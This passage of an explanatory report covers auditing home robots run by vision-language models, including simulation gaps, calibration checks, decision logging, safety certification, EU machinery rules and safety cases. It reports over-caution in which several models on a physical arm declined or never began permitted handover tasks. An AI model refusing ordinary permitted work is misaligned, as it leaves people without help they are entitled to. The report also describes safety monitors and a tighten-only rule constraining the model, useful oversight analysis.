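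A clean record in simulation proves much less, because the failure rate depends on how well the simulator copies homes, people and the robot itself. Utomo lists ER 2's scores for directing the same kind of work through different executors: 42.9% with a simulated VLA, 60.0% with a real one, and 74.0% with a person operating the robot by remote control. The simulation made the system look worse than it was, but an auditor can't assume that simulations will always err in that direction.

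Robots may also behave differently around real people. Zhu and colleagues found that several models were more cautious near people on the physical arm than in simulation, and call this the "Human-Presence Gap". In simulation, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely declined tasks that involved people. On the physical arm, neither they nor Claude Opus 5.5 nor Gemini 4 Argon ever safely moved a cleaver around a hand or handed someone a small knife. In many trials, they didn't start the movement. Testing only in simulation would have missed this over-caution, which might keep a home robot from handing someone their tea.

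Checking whether a simulator gets the harm rate right takes more physical runs than most studies have done. GPT-6 Astra's harm rate was 11.2% in simulation and 15.4% on the physical arm, but the physical rate comes from 2 harmful runs in 13, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 2% to 45%. The similarity of the two rates is therefore weak evidence that the simulator is accurate. Simulation is most useful for choosing which scenes to test physically, and the failure rate should come from the physical runs.

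### Test the robot's probabilities and record its decisions

If the robot estimates the chance that a toddler is present, the auditor should check its calibration. If it put that chance at about 1% in each of 2,000 scenes, about 20 of them should contain a toddler. If 60 do, the true rate is three times the estimate. If the same error applies to smaller chances, the robot should slow down when its estimate reaches 1 in 5,700 instead of 1 in 1,900.

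The paired scenes can't be used directly to check calibration, because the auditor put a toddler in half of them. That check needs scenes collected as they occur in homes. The auditor should also check calibration separately in dim light and in cluttered rooms, since estimates that are too high in one setting can cancel out estimates that are too low in another.

Even a thorough audit will miss some hazards, so the robot has to record enough for someone to work out later why it moved as it did. After a spill on a laptop, for example, the record should show whether the error came from the VLM, the map or the arm.

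| What to record | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Camera images from the last 30 seconds or so | What was visible, and when |
| The model's prompt and output, with the time of the image it used | Whether it recognised the hazard, and how old its information was |
| The active limits and the map they came from | Whether the boundary was in the right place |
| The speed requested, the speed allowed and the speed measured | Whether the planner, the filter or the motors caused the movement |
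| Readings from the safety-rated sensors | Whether a protective stop should have triggered |
| Software versions, household settings and overrides | Whether an update or a person had changed the robot's caution |

All of these need timestamps from the same clock, because an error of half a second can make it look as if the robot braked before the toddler appeared. With the images and the exact model version, an investigator can replay the decision with the toddler edited out. If the output stays the same, the robot probably wasn't responding to the toddler.

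Such records are intrusive in a home. Utomo reports that Google requires that people near a robot running its models be informed and consent, and asks that their faces be blurred. A sensible compromise is to have the robot overwrite its images continuously and save them only after a collision, a hard stop or a close pass by a child.

### Why a learned scene reader is hard to certify

The machinery standard ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions by performance level, from a to e. At level d, a function may fail dangerously between once in a million and once in ten million hours. Level e is ten times stricter. The designer picks the level based on how severe the injury could be, how often people are exposed, and whether they could avoid the harm. A serious scald to a toddler who can't get out of the way would call for level d or e. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 generally required level d for the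 safety functions of industrial robots.

A scene reader is very far from meeting that standard. Suppose a child enters the robot's path once an hour and the model misses one child in 100. It then fails dangerously about once in 100 hours, 10,000 times more often than the upper limit for level d. A better model would fail less often, but testing alone could hardly prove that it met the limit. By the rule of three, showing that it fails dangerously less than once in a million hours takes three million hours of testing without such a failure. A thousand robots running day and night would need about four months, and updating the model could make the results obsolete.

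Engineers usually calculate a performance level instead of proving it this way. They use the known failure rates of parts, the structure of the circuit, and how many faults the system detects by itself, and they follow strict rules for writing and checking software. This works for a relay that wears out, but a VLM can overlook a child without any part failing, and nobody can check its weights line by line against a specification. Adding a second channel helps when parts fail independently, but two VLMs may well miss the same child.

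The usual solution is to put a simple, safety-rated monitor beneath the learned model, such as a laser scanner that slows or stops the robot when anything comes too close. The scanner can do this without recognising a child. The manufacturer can also mark blind corners on a fixed map and have a safety controller enforce a low speed there. The tighten-only rule keeps the VLM from loosening these limits.

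The monitor doesn't cover semantic hazards, so if only the scene reader prevents the robot from spilling tea on a toddler, that protection has no rating. The designer should first look for a change that makes safety depend less on the scene reader's judgement. A mug with a spill-proof lid would protect the toddler and the laptop better than most improvements to the VLM. The robot could also refuse to carry hot drinks without a lid in any household with small children.

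### What EU law asks from January 2027

EU Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 applies from 20 January 2027. According to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), changes to the EU AI Act's timetable don't delay this date. The trade site also reports that a review of five ISO documents relevant to humanoids and legged robots found that none had been published. Manufacturers will therefore have to comply before they have standards that describe how.

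Under the Regulation, manufacturers can't certify their own safety components if these use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A notified body, an independent organisation that an EU country has designated for the purpose, must assess them. The same rule applies to machinery with such safety systems built in, but the assessment then covers only the learning system.

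For such a system, the Regulation also requires the manufacturer to set the limits of each safety function in its risk assessment. Nothing the machine learns may change the settings in a way that could create a hazard. The machine must keep to its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. It must also record data on the software's safety-related decisions and keep them for a year, so that authorities can check compliance. A robot that uses the caution it infers from its surroundings only to tighten certified limits fits these rules well.

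It is less clear which home robots fall under them. A VLM whose weights stay fixed after sale does not obviously "evolve", so a manufacturer might argue that it needs no outside assessment. The argument is weaker if the robot keeps learning from the household. A manufacturer could also say that the laser scanner performs the safety function and the VLM only makes the robot more considerate. That is fair for collisions, but inconsistent with a risk assessment in which the manufacturer relies on the VLM to keep hot tea away from children.

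The Regulation also excludes some electrical household appliances that other EU laws cover, so a manufacturer must first determine whether its robot counts as machinery. Le Fil Robotique notes that the rules depend on how people will use a robot, and that the same humanoid may fall under different standards in a factory and in a service role.

### Put the evidence into a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is safe enough for a particular use. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that mainly concerns driverless vehicles, requires one. The manufacturer has to state its claims, support each one, have someone independent assess the argument, and keep checking it once the product is in use. The standard doesn't set a minimum number of miles driven or a maximum number of failures.

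This can make the testing manageable. Suppose a manufacturer lets the robot go fast whenever its camera shows no toddler. It claims that a toddler is nearby on 1% of errands and that the camera misses at most 2% of them. It also uses the earlier illustrative scald rates of 1 in 1,000 at the fast speed and 1 in 20,000 at the slow one. The chance of a scald per errand is then

0.01 × (0.02 × 1/1,000 + 0.98 × 1/20,000)

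or about 1 in 1.4 million. Showing this directly would take more than four million errands without a scald. Showing that the camera misses at most 2% of toddlers takes only 150 clean scenes with a toddler, as long as they are varied enough.

The argument then depends on all four numbers, and the scald rates are the weakest because nobody has measured them for home robots. UL 4600 addresses this by calling for measurements that would reveal a false assumption after launch. For example, the manufacturer might have claimed that the robot passes a toddler at more than 0.25 m/s no more than once in 5,000 errands. If the logs show one such pass in every 500 errands, the safety case no longer holds, and the manufacturer should slow its robots down before anyone is hurt.

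UL 3300 fits a kitchen robot better. It covers service, education and entertainment robots for homes and businesses. As a product standard, it deals mostly with the machine's own hazards, such as fire, electric shock and moving parts. A robot could probably meet such requirements without getting any credit for inferring how careful to be, which is reasonable because nobody can yet rate that ability. But a parent can learn very little from that certificate about whether the robot will keep hot tea away from a child, so the manufacturer should publish the results of its paired scenes with it.
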